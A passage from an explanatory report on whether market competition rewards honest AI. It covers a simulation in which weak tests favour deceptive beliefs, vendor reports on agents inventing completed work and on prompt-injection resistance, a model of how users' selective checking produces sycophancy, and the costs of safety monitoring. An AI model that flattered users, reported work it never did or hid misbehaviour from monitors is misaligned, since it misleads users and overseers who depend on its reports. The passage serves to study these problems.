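The share of deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but score well on the test, is 25 percent when test scores are unrelated to real value and still about 10 percent when *ρ* is 0.8. When scores were unrelated to value, selection raised the share from 25 to about 35 percent, because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

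In another version, Eicher drew 10 percent of the beliefs from a mostly deceptive cluster, and 31.8 percent of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The second figure counts every belief that scores well and does harm, including any from the other clusters, so selection probably explains only part of the difference.

Eicher also tried improving the tests. Making them better at detecting real value reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores, which might discourage companies that advertise their scores from using them. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself. Combining better detection, changing questions and random variation among models reduced deception the most, by 8.7 percentage points, without lowering scores. The simulation included no real AI systems, so it shows how a weak test could favor deception but not how often this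 happens.

### What customers can check

Customers reward reliability when they can see it. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, and a business that uses AI agents loses money if an agent reports work it never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and that it was much less likely to invent completed work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads.

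Developers also correct faults that many users like. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet model on sycophancy and most other measures of alignment. Competition may have contributed to these gains, since a reputation for honesty attracts customers, but laws, bad publicity and the developers' own concerns may have contributed too. US law, for example, already bans deceptive sales claims. OpenAI also restricts how people train its models. It refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o mini on election speeches, though it allowed training on sales pitches and social media posts.

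Checking an AI system's answers can encourage flattery if users check selectively. Suppose a user thinks her house is worth $300,000, and an AI system's evidence points to $340,000. If it answers $310,000, she will probably accept the figure, but $340,000 might surprise her enough that she looks it up. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose AI is less reliable on some topic than the company advertises. Checks tend to expose this, so if users check surprising answers much more often than others, the company does best by moving some answers toward what users already believe. The company gains nothing from agreement itself. If users checked all answers equally often, it would do best by exaggerating, because bold answers make an AI system seem well informed. The model is untested, but it gives a plausible reason why even users who care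 only about accuracy may end up with an AI system that flatters them.

Customers can hardly check for rare failures or misbehavior that an AI system hides. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," because recent disclosures of incidents had made the company less certain. Developers can look for hidden misbehavior, but this takes resources. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI has added 20 percent to its computing needs for safety monitoring. A customer comparing two models' answers would see no benefit from that monitoring, so a rival that skipped it could charge less for answers that look just as good.
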